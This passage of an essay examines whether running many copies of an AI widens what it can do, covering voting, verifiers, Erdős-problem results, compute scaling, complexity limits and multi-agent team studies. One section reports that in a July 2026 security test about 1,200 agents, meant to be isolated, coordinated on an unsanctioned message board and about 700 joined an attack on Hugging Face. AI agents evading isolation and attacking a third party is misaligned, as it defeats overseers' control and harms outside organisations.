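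Real tests sometimes pass wrong solutions and fail correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite came with tests that could give different results for the same fix, so an attempt might pass by luck. They also found that for 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests failed some solutions that the problem set listed as correct. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan developed the objection later in 2024, in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They found that among solutions that passed a standard set of programming tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, so retrying could not always bring a weak model up to the level of a strong one.

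People can check the answers, but running more copies of an AI doesn't give them more time to do it. In one round of the First Proof project, which gives AI systems unpublished research problems, thirty expert referees judged 39 submitted proofs, with two or three referees per proof. Judging ten thousand attempts would have taken them years.

### Taking a vote

The copies can vote on an answer without a verifier. Suppose 101 copies answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 98 percent of the time. If each copy is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. Voting makes the group more likely to give whichever answer the model usually gives, whether that answer is right or wrong.

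Copies with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, then n votes are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten, and no number of copies can be worth more than ten. Eleven independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time reach the right decision about 75 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for 101. In the extreme case, nearly all the copies get the same 60 percent of questions right and the same 40 percent wrong, and voting adds nothing.

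Voting works better on questions with many possible answers. If 40 percent of the attempts give the right answer and the rest are spread over dozens of different wrong ones, the right answer wins easily. It loses if 30 percent of attempts are right and 35 percent make the same mistake. So voting can make an AI reliable on questions it already often gets right, but it doesn't help when the right answer appears only once in a thousand attempts. Finding those rare right answers matters most for widening the range of tasks an AI can do, and it requires a verifier.

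### Sixty-eight open problems

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. According to the Russian article *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), Google DeepMind's agent AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars of compute per problem. Its full version coordinates several agents that search in parallel. The researchers then tried those nine problems with a simpler agent that only alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean. It also solved all nine, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

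*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts that result more strictly. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of them. In one of the others, the word "density" had several possible meanings, and the agent settled the problem for only two. Lean can confirm that a proof matches a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement is the question they meant to ask.

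They also set up a more controlled test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to produce a complete Lean proof or disproof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

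The organisers then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all its attempts, it solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
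| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

This looks more like the uneven sets in the earlier table than like the first column. GPT-6 Astra could solve two of the problems fairly reliably and three some of the time. All 172 attempts at the other 56 failed, which suggests an average chance of success below 2 percent per attempt. If the chance were 1 percent on each problem, a few hundred attempts at each would solve nearly all of them, but if it is zero on most, even a million copies would not solve those. Two to five attempts per problem are too few to distinguish these cases, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

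Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, although some of the money went to solving the same problems again. Some of the repeat solutions used different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contained three, while the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

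The scores may also understate what the model can do in mathematics, because it has to translate its argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI proof about another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

A proof that passes the check can still be useless for other purposes, such as explaining why the result is true. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. This 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.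 The 17 million lines of Lean passed several independent checks, but Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages and he gave up on it. AI can apparently now establish that the hypothesis is true, but the extra compute has so far not produced a readable explanation of why.

### What a different model added

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large set that OpenAI released on 6 October, produced with a model it has not made public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company gave this model's agents about 4,000 problems and that they solved 372. The average solution took as much compute as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. If failed attempts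 used as much compute as successful ones, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of reasoning for each problem solved.

So replacing the model seems to have added more solutions in a few weeks than $200,000 of extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra had. This is some evidence against the idea that copies can replace training. But the comparison is loose. Only 127 of the solved problems came with proof code that a computer can check, and OpenAI has not revealed which problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat such claims as unverified until other people can run the model.

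A study by McFadyen and colleagues, quoted in METR's 2026 note on measuring the abilities of AI agents, supports the same conclusion. They compared successive generations of models at different levels of spending and found that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks and completing them more reliably, and less by doing the same tasks with less compute.

### Why gains often follow the logarithm of compute

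A copy that reasons for longer can build on its earlier steps, notice a mistake and go back. Its score still often grows with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount.

One reason is that problems differ enormously in how much work they take. Suppose a tenth of the problems in a set each need between $1 and $10 of reasoning, another tenth between $10 and $100, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the budget per problem is then enough to solve another tenth of the set. Another reason is that the number of possibilities multiplies with each step of a search. If a negotiation allows ten plausible replies at each turn, looking one turn further ahead means considering ten times as many sequences of replies.

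If each tenfold increase in compute raises a score by the same amount, a thousandfold increase raises it by only three times that amount. Results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind program for programming contests, roughly fit this rule. According to a summary by Kapoor and colleagues that METR quotes, AlphaCode solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15 percent with 1,000 retries and over 30 percent with a million. Each thousandfold increase added about 15 points. If that pattern continued, a billion attempts per problem would bring the score to about 45 percent.

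Returns sometimes follow a power law instead, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the result by a fixed factor. A thousand times the compute gives about 32 times the result if the result grows as the square root of compute, but only about twice the result if it grows as the tenth root. Returns diminish in both cases, but only square-root growth could make AI extremely capable on any reasonable budget.

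The choice of scale can also hide large gains. METR suggests counting "nines" of reliability, so that 90 percent success is one nine and 99.9 percent is three. If a single attempt succeeds half the time and a perfect verifier is available, all ten of ten attempts fail once in 1,024 times, which is about three nines. Every ten further attempts add about three more nines, though the second ten raise the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The extra nines may matter more than the percentage to a client who loses everything when a contract fails.

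If a model's scores keep rising with the budget, a score at one budget isn't enough to show what the model can do. METR lists several alternatives, including the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as people who spend the same amount. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents are ahead at low spending and people catch up at high spending. It also cites measurements in which agents' performance had not levelled off. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, agents succeeded so often that it could not calculate how long a task they could handle.

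### Ord's half-life

The usual way of measuring that length is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested a simple rule for longer and shorter tasks. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, then its success rate decays like a radioactive substance. For a task that takes a person time t, and a time horizon h,

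success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at a quarter of four-hour tasks and at one in 1,024 twenty-hour tasks. It would reach 90 percent success only on tasks of about 18 minutes, and 99 percent only on tasks of less than two minutes.

Combining this with the coverage formula gives the horizon for many copies. With a perfect verifier checking the finished attempts, a thousand copies would have an even chance of completing a 21-hour task, compared with a two-hour task for a single copy. A million copies would manage about 41 hours. Each thousandfold increase adds about 20 hours, so the length of the task also grows with the logarithm of the number of copies.

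Retrying takes far less time if someone can check the work along the way. If the 20-hour task is divided into ten two-hour parts, each with its own test, the agent has a 50 percent chance on each part and needs two tries per part on average. It then finishes after about 40 hours of work, instead of the roughly 20,000 hours it would need if it started over after every failure. Bun's million automatic checks probably helped the port to Rust in a similar way. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would also break the half-life rule, because an error would no longer make the whole attempt fail. The rule therefore fits best where errors go unnoticed until the end, as they might in a long legal argument that nobody tests until the trial.

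### What the longest tasks cost

Ord raised a different worry in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). If the time horizon has grown partly because developers spend more on each task, the newest abilities may be too expensive to use. He divided the cost of a task by the hours it would take a person, using figures read off a METR chart of how each model's horizon grew with spending.

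At its cheapest point, each model cost less than the $120 an hour of a human software engineer. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. The hourly cost rose steeply towards the longest tasks each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about $240 instead of $10. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half the time.

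Ord defined a saturation point where a 10 percent increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent. If the curve kept that slope, a thousand times the spending would double the horizon. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so he expected real use to lag further and further behind the headline trend. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were probably too high, and that some models gave their answers only at the last moment, which made their curves look flat too early.

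The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the more pessimistic part of this forecast, at least in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open problems cost between $47 and $1,384 each. At Ord's rate for a software engineer, $1,384 pays for less than 12 hours of work, and one of the problems had been open since Erdős posed it in 1931. Including every failed attempt, the five solutions cost about $44,000 each, or about nine weeks of an engineer's time. That is a lot to spend on one software task, but very little for a result that Adamczewski and Bloom expected to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

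But these results don't refute the pattern that Ord found within a single model. GPT-6 Astra solved its two easiest problems cheaply and every time, but the other three cost more and it often failed to solve them. The results also don't repeat his calculation for long software projects, where an agent has to keep many parts consistent and the tests are weaker checks than Lean. Because prices have fallen so quickly, his analysis is more convincing as a warning about the cost of the hardest tasks each model can do than as a forecast that the best models would become uneconomic.

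### Problems whose cost doubles with each step

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and it provides a more general objection to relying on compute. Suppose a method can handle a problem of size 50 and is then given a thousand times the compute.

| How the cost grows | Largest size with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 50,000 |
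| With the square of size | About 1,580 |
| With the cube of size | 500 |
| Doubles with each extra unit | About 60 |

In the last row, the extra compute adds ten units, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A million times the compute would add twenty. Guessing an encryption key works like this, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, have both used such facts to argue that AI will run into hard limits.

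In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern breaks the argument into premises: most important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, hard problems can be solved only at small sizes, the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones, and slightly larger solutions bring only slightly greater rewards. Gwern rejects nearly all of these premises.

The first reply is that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people seldom need those. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they have found a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. It can also be easier to change the problem than to solve it. A warehouse can put markings on the floor instead of buying robots that see as well as people, and spies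 who want to read an encrypted message often steal the key instead of guessing it.

Gwern also points out that the theory ignores constant factors. Two methods can have the same growth rate even though one runs a thousand times faster. Gwern adds that Naam assumes a fixed amount of compute, while a successful AI could acquire more. That reply is weak when each additional unit doubles the compute required, because a thousandfold increase in hardware then adds only about ten units.

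Walsh notes that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve them in every case, and that no increase in performance changes this. Yampolskiy rightly replies that an AI doesn't have to solve impossible problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He also suggests that other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, would avoid most of the limits, which is much more doubtful. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson warns in his blog's banner that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel.

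Better methods are a stronger reply, and AI has begun to find them. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) lists faster ways to multiply large numbers and matrices among the October results, though neither is faster in practice yet. Another result is a way to compute a Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in time that grows slightly more slowly with the size of the input than with earlier methods. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new growth rate as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. Even for an input of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, that exponent by itself saves less than a trillionth of the work. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the method soon, but he thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas behind the release would find practical uses for some of them.

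Approximation and better methods weaken the complexity objection, but someone still has to think of them, so they barely support the claim that copying is enough.

Gwern's remaining reply is that small advantages can have large effects, especially in competition. Based on their chess ratings, the program Komodo should have scored about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, at his peak, and would have had about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. A shipping company that plans its routes 1 or 2 percent better than its rivals may take much of their business, because profit margins are only a few percent of revenue. Such advantages can increase an AI's power over events without widening the range of tasks it can do. But they depend on a contest in which doing slightly better is enough to win, and a proof with one step missing gets no such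 benefit from being nearly complete.

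## Getting a group of copies to do what one cannot

When many copies attempt the same problem separately, the extra copies help only if one of them succeeds. But an organisation can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. No single lawyer could handle the purchase of a company with subsidiaries in thirty countries, but a law firm can, because it puts tax lawyers, employment lawyers and local experts on the deal and combines what they find. The researchers in a field likewise know far more together than any one of them does. If copies of an AI could organise themselves like this, a large group might have a wider task range than any of its members, and step 5 of the argument could hold even where repeated attempts fail.

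Genewein and colleagues treat this as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They draw on philosophical work about group agents, which are organisations whose views and aims differ from those of their members, and suggest that fully automated corporations could become group agents too. However, copies of one model don't differ from one another, unlike the people in a human firm.

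### What remains when the members are identical

A human group can outdo an individual for at least four reasons. It has more people to do the work, its members specialise, they think differently enough to catch one another's mistakes, and they can build on what earlier members worked out.

Copying an AI easily adds workers, which helps whenever the work can be divided. Copies can also build on accumulated knowledge by reading one another's notes and using one another's programs. But a single copy can also benefit from stored notes and programs. A thousand copies would produce them sooner, though one copy that keeps good records can build up its own collection.

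It is less clear that copies gain from specialising. People specialise mostly because learning a field takes years and nobody has time to learn them all. Each copy of a trained model already has whatever tax law and employment law the model learned, so telling one copy to act as the tax lawyer doesn't teach it any more tax law. Genewein and colleagues call specialisation in today's AI groups "often superficial", because it usually consists of giving a general-purpose model different instructions. They think such groups often gain from working in parallel instead, and that it is unclear whether this will change.

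Copies could specialise more deeply if a developer trained one further on tax cases and then ran thousands of copies of it. The firm would then have several different models, each copied many times, and would look more like a human organisation. Copies can also specialise for a single job by reading different files. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather. Dividing the work helps AI copies because each can work with only a limited amount of material at once. If one copy reads the leases, the others are free to work on tax.

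Copying harms diversity most, because copies share the same blind spots. Chance and different instructions make their work vary, but neither gives a copy knowledge that the model lacks.

There is also a more general reason to expect less from copies than from colleagues. By playing each part in turn, one copy could do whatever a team of identical copies does, if it had enough time and could keep track of everything. A firm's tax lawyer can't do all her colleagues' work, because she doesn't know employment law. A team of copies can still do better than one copy if there is a deadline, if the material is too much for one copy to handle, or if a fresh copy spots a mistake that the original keeps repeating. These advantages come from the limits of a single copy and would shrink as those limits did.

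### What copies have that colleagues lack

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI could surpass people even if it only imitated human goals and ways of thinking, because it could communicate at high bandwidth and run many instances in parallel. The owner can also give every copy the same full record and the same aim, which could reduce the briefing and rivalry that human firms spend money managing.

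These advantages are weaker in practice than they sound, because a copy has to read a shared record to use it and can keep only a limited amount of text in view. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tool in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents. The lead agent could hold 200,000 tokens, so it saved its plan separately in case the system cut off earlier text. With that limit, 500 contracts of 10,000 tokens each would fill the working memory of 25 copies. If a clause read by one copy conflicts with a clause read by another, the team will find the conflict only if both copies report those clauses. Later models can hold more text, but the amount is still limited.

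Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this loss a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, and attribute it to every agent having to compress what it knows into messages. They cite a finding that after ten interactions, different agents' beliefs about the state of their environment overlapped by only 34 percent.

High bandwidth may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, that people form deep models and abstractions partly because they communicate slowly. A lawyer with five minutes to brief a judge has to work out what matters. A machine that can send everything may never have to do this, and so may not learn how. This is speculative, and models trained on human writing do seem to have picked up many human abstractions.

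Having the same aim does not guarantee good teamwork. Some of Anthropic's early agents started 50 subagents for a simple question or distracted one another with constant updates. When subagents received a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Nobody had told them which part of the question each should answer. Engineers reduced such problems by having the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries.

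Instructions can fix a shared bias only after somebody notices it. Human testers found that Anthropic's early agents consistently chose websites designed to rank highly in search results over better sources such as academic papers. More copies would have collected more of the same bad material, and their agreement might have made it look reliable. Anthropic added rules about source quality, which helped.

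Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, conclude that the number of copies is "an inadequate measure of effective capability". They argue that the copies' outputs may not be independent, coordination may be unreliable, and useful work may depend on local information, tools and permissions that copying doesn't provide. Copies that share a model can also share a vulnerability, so one successful trick might work against all of them. A million copies could therefore achieve anything from slightly more than one copy to a great deal more, depending on how they work together. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much such a group gains, even when its copies start with different instructions.

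### One agent against several on the same budget

Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among the subagents, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

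The team seems to have done what one member could not, but it also had more compute. Anthropic doesn't say that it gave both sides the same budget, and this research tool typically uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that token use explained 80 percent of the differences in performance. It concludes that teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". A team is still useful when a single agent would run out of room before using that many tokens, but measuring what organisation adds requires giving the single agent the same budget as the team.

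Kim and colleagues ran such a comparison on 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They gave every system the same prompts and tools and tried to match the compute. Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a leader assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the members debated one another. A hybrid team had both a leader and some direct contact between members. The table gives average success rates.

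| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
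| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

The average change across all the tasks and kinds of team was a loss of 0.3 percent, but this includes a relative gain of 80.8 percent in finance and a loss of 70 percent in Minecraft. The small differences in the software and typed-command rows may be due to chance, since those tests used only 20 tasks each.

The agents' records help explain the extremes. A financial question about a merger divides naturally into parts. In a centralised team, one agent read the regulatory news, another read the company's official filings, and a third examined the effect on operations. The leader then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources in turn and examined none of them in depth. The Minecraft tasks were chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks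 and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

The poor results of independent teams are weaker evidence about copying than they seem, because the teams' answers went into the final output without a vote or any other check. The output therefore included both good and bad answers. In centralised teams, the leader caught some errors. For example, in 8.3 percent of cases, agents in these teams left out a relevant fact they had already established, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents. Hybrid teams had a new kind of failure in 12.4 percent of cases, when members misread messages, disagreed about who should do what or worked from different versions of the facts.

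The budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Kim and colleagues report that centralised teams had about a third as many successes per token as single agents, though their overall success rates were nearly the same. That would imply that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams had an advantage, which makes their losses more convincing and their gain in finance less so.

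### A rule of thumb and a ceiling

From these results, Kim and colleagues derived a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of the tasks. A good single agent plausibly leaves a team less to improve, and the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task. But the exact figure is uncertain, because it comes from dividing one statistical estimate by another, and one of them, the direct effect of having more agents, could easily be zero.

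They also found that the number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, grew faster than the number of agents. For n agents, the total was roughly

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Ten agents would take about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent in the experiments. With the same total compute, each turn would get less than a twentieth of what a single agent's turn gets. Kim and colleagues therefore describe three or four agents as a hard ceiling when total compute is fixed.

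That seems too strong. The formula comes from averages over a few kinds of small team, some of which talk much more than others, and a large organisation doesn't have to let everyone talk to everyone. The paper's tests with up to nine agents also fit the ceiling badly. Teams of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven members. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams did best with fewer, and centralised teams gained less and less from each member after the fifth.

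There is only weak evidence so far that mixing different models helps, as it should if identical members are the problem. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web searches, some combining models from different developers and others combining models from the same one. The centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. The decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. But a team with a weak Anthropic model as leader and stronger ones as subagents succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when all were strong. A team of models trained as specialists in different fields might gain more, but Kim and colleagues left that for future work.

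### Results from 2026

Yang and Shi (2026), two students at the University of Pennsylvania, applied the 45 percent rule to customer service, where an agent has to hold a conversation and follow company policy. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, they compared a single agent with a team of three copies of the same model in about 7,950 simulated conversations about airlines, shops and telephone service. One copy planned and talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third gave advice on policy. They capped the number of tokens the team could write in each conversation, based on what the single agent had used.

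The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. It also did worse, by 13 and 22 points, in the two cases where the rule predicted it would do better. When Yang and Shi removed the cap in those two cases, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. They detected no reduction in wrongful changes to the database, which they had hoped the extra copies would prevent. The team more often ran out of budget or failed to act.

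The study gives good reason to be wary of this design, but the team was at a serious disadvantage. The copy that made the plans never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run it on the full set of conversations. When a different model played the customer, the one tie became a 10-point gain for the team. A better team might do much better, though a conversation with one customer is hard to divide among copies.

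Other results Yang and Shi summarise mostly support the same conclusion. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal thinking budgets, and the single agent was best or tied at all but the smallest. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a single agent that makes perfect use of everything in view is at least as efficient with information as any team. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote among five answers from one model, even at up to ten times the cost. One set of hard mathematics problems was an exception.

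Kang and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result by adding a verifier that compares an agent's proposed action with the conversation so far. On the airline tasks, the share that the agent completed in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. They didn't match the compute, so part of the gain may come from the extra compute. Still, checking one proposed action is a small, clearly defined job, and it needs little of the back-and-forth that made the three-copy team use so much compute.

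### Splitting a budget among voters

With a fixed amount of compute, each added copy leaves less for the others. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses this choice between making one agent stronger and running more agents, assuming that over some range an agent's performance grows as a power β of its compute.

A simple case shows what is at stake. Suppose n copies vote on a yes-or-no question and each does slightly better than a coin toss. Call the difference its edge. If the copies share the budget equally, each one's edge is smaller than a single copy's by a factor of n^β. If their errors are independent, voting multiplies a small edge by about √n. Compared with one copy that gets the whole budget, the group's edge is therefore

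n^(1/2 − β)

times as large. Splitting the budget pays if β is below one half. When the copies share errors, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the group's relative edge becomes

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)) / n^β

The table uses β = 0.25, which means that sixteen times the compute doubles a copy's edge.

| Copies sharing the budget | Edge if errors are independent | Edge if the correlation is 0.1 |
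|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

If their errors are independent, a thousand weak copies easily beat one strong copy. If the errors are even modestly correlated, the strong copy beats the thousand, and ten copies become the best of the four options. If the owner can give each new copy its own compute, adding voters eventually stops helping but does no harm. Real teams can divide the work instead of voting on it, so the table doesn't show how well copies would do a job like the financial analysis.

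### Crowds against chess champions

Two chess games have tested whether a large group of people could match the world's top-ranked player at the time. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move, in an internet game that lasted 62 moves and four months. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen drew with more than 143,000 people under similar rules, in a form of chess that shuffles the starting position.

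Hardly any of those 143,000 people could have drawn with Carlsen on their own, so the crowd played far better than its typical member. Voting was only part of the reason. Kasparov's opponents had several strong young players recommending moves, and they analysed the game in a public forum. Weaker players could recognise a good idea once somebody else had found and explained it, so the crowd could play better than its average member by following its best ones.

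A group of identical copies has no best member to follow. If 143,000 copies of an average club player had voted on moves against Carlsen, the vote would have cancelled out their random mistakes but not their shared misunderstandings. They could have divided up the analysis, with each copy examining a different line of play, but each might still have misjudged a difficult position, however many copies there were.

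Each of these was a single game, and nobody repeated either with a crowd of a hundred or with only the fifty strongest members. Some voters may also have consulted computers. We therefore can't tell from these games how much the last 100,000 people added, or whether the crowd would have beaten Carlsen if it had been organised better than by a daily vote. The games do show that a large and varied group can match a level of skill that almost none of its members have.

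### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

The experiments used small teams that researchers had designed. In July 2026 a far larger group of agents coordinated without anyone asking them to. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

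That is nearly 60 messages or files per agent, in a group hundreds of times larger than the teams that Kim and colleagues studied. It is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate in groups larger than a handful, and without a human to organise them. But there was no smaller group for comparison, so the numbers alone don't show that 700 agents achieved something ten could not have, or how much of their communication was useful.

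### When a group adds only cost

The clearest sign that a team is doing nothing one copy cannot is that a single copy does just as well with the team's whole budget. That budget should count tokens read as well as tokens written. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so counting only written tokens can greatly understate the compute used by a team whose members all read the same files.

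A second sign is whether the work gets worse when the owner removes one of the roles. If a law firm has one copy drafting contracts and another reviewing them, it can switch off the reviewer for a sample of contracts and have a lawyer count the mistakes. A reviewer that shares the drafter's blind spots may write pages of sensible comments and still miss the drafter's errors.

The records may also show that the agents spend their turns assigning, summarising and acknowledging work that one of them could have finished in three steps. This is likely when each step depends on the last, or when every agent needs to see the whole file.

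Sometimes a team of copies beats a single copy, but a better model would beat the team for less money. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. An owner in that position should pay for a better model before paying for more copies of the old one.

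## Using the copies to improve the skill they share

The copies might be able to build that better model themselves. If an AI's base skill includes AI research, its owner can set 10,000 copies to work on a successor and then copy the successor. This is the strongest reply to the objection that copying leaves a skill unchanged, because the successor might be able to do things the original copies still can't. Genewein and colleagues think a weak form of this is plausibly happening already, with today's models producing better training data for the next ones.

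It is a second argument, however, with premises of its own:

1. The base skill includes AI research, or enough of it that people can do the rest.
2. Adding researchers speeds up research even if the supply of chips stays the same.
3. The discoveries widen the next model's task range, instead of only making the old model cheaper to run.
4. Each improvement helps enough with finding the next one to keep progress going.

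Concluding that the copies could produce a slightly better successor requires only premises 1 to 3. Concluding that they could produce an extremely capable one also requires premise 4, unless a single round of research brings an enormous improvement. In either case, copying supplies research labour, but the improvement also depends on how good the copies are at research and how many improvements are left to find.

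### What a thousand times the researchers would add

A thousand times as many researchers won't make discoveries a thousand times as fast, because many of them will pursue the same ideas. Economists often describe this by assuming that the rate of discovery grows as a power of the amount of research labour S:

rate of discovery = constant × S^λ

The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If it is 0.5, a thousand times the researchers produce 1,000^0.5, or about 32, times the output, and if it is 0.75, they produce about 178 times. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula doesn't limit total output, but when λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

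In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set λ to 0.75, so a hundred times the effort makes research about thirty times faster. They take this value from research on the whole economy and say that λ is hard to estimate.

λ might be higher for AI copies than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an argument that about half of the apparent duplication among people arises because the most able people go into research first, so a growing profession takes in weaker recruits. The ten-thousandth copy of an AI is as able as the first, which would bring λ closer to 1. But copies with the same training probably have the same ideas more often than people do, which would lower λ. None of these values of λ comes from measuring AI copies.

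λ might also change as the number of researchers grows. The effective number of human researchers has grown about twentyfold since 1930, but the formula would have to hold for increases of a thousandfold or more. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In that version, ten million times as many researchers would make progress only about 13 times faster, compared with about 178,000 times faster if λ stayed at 0.75.

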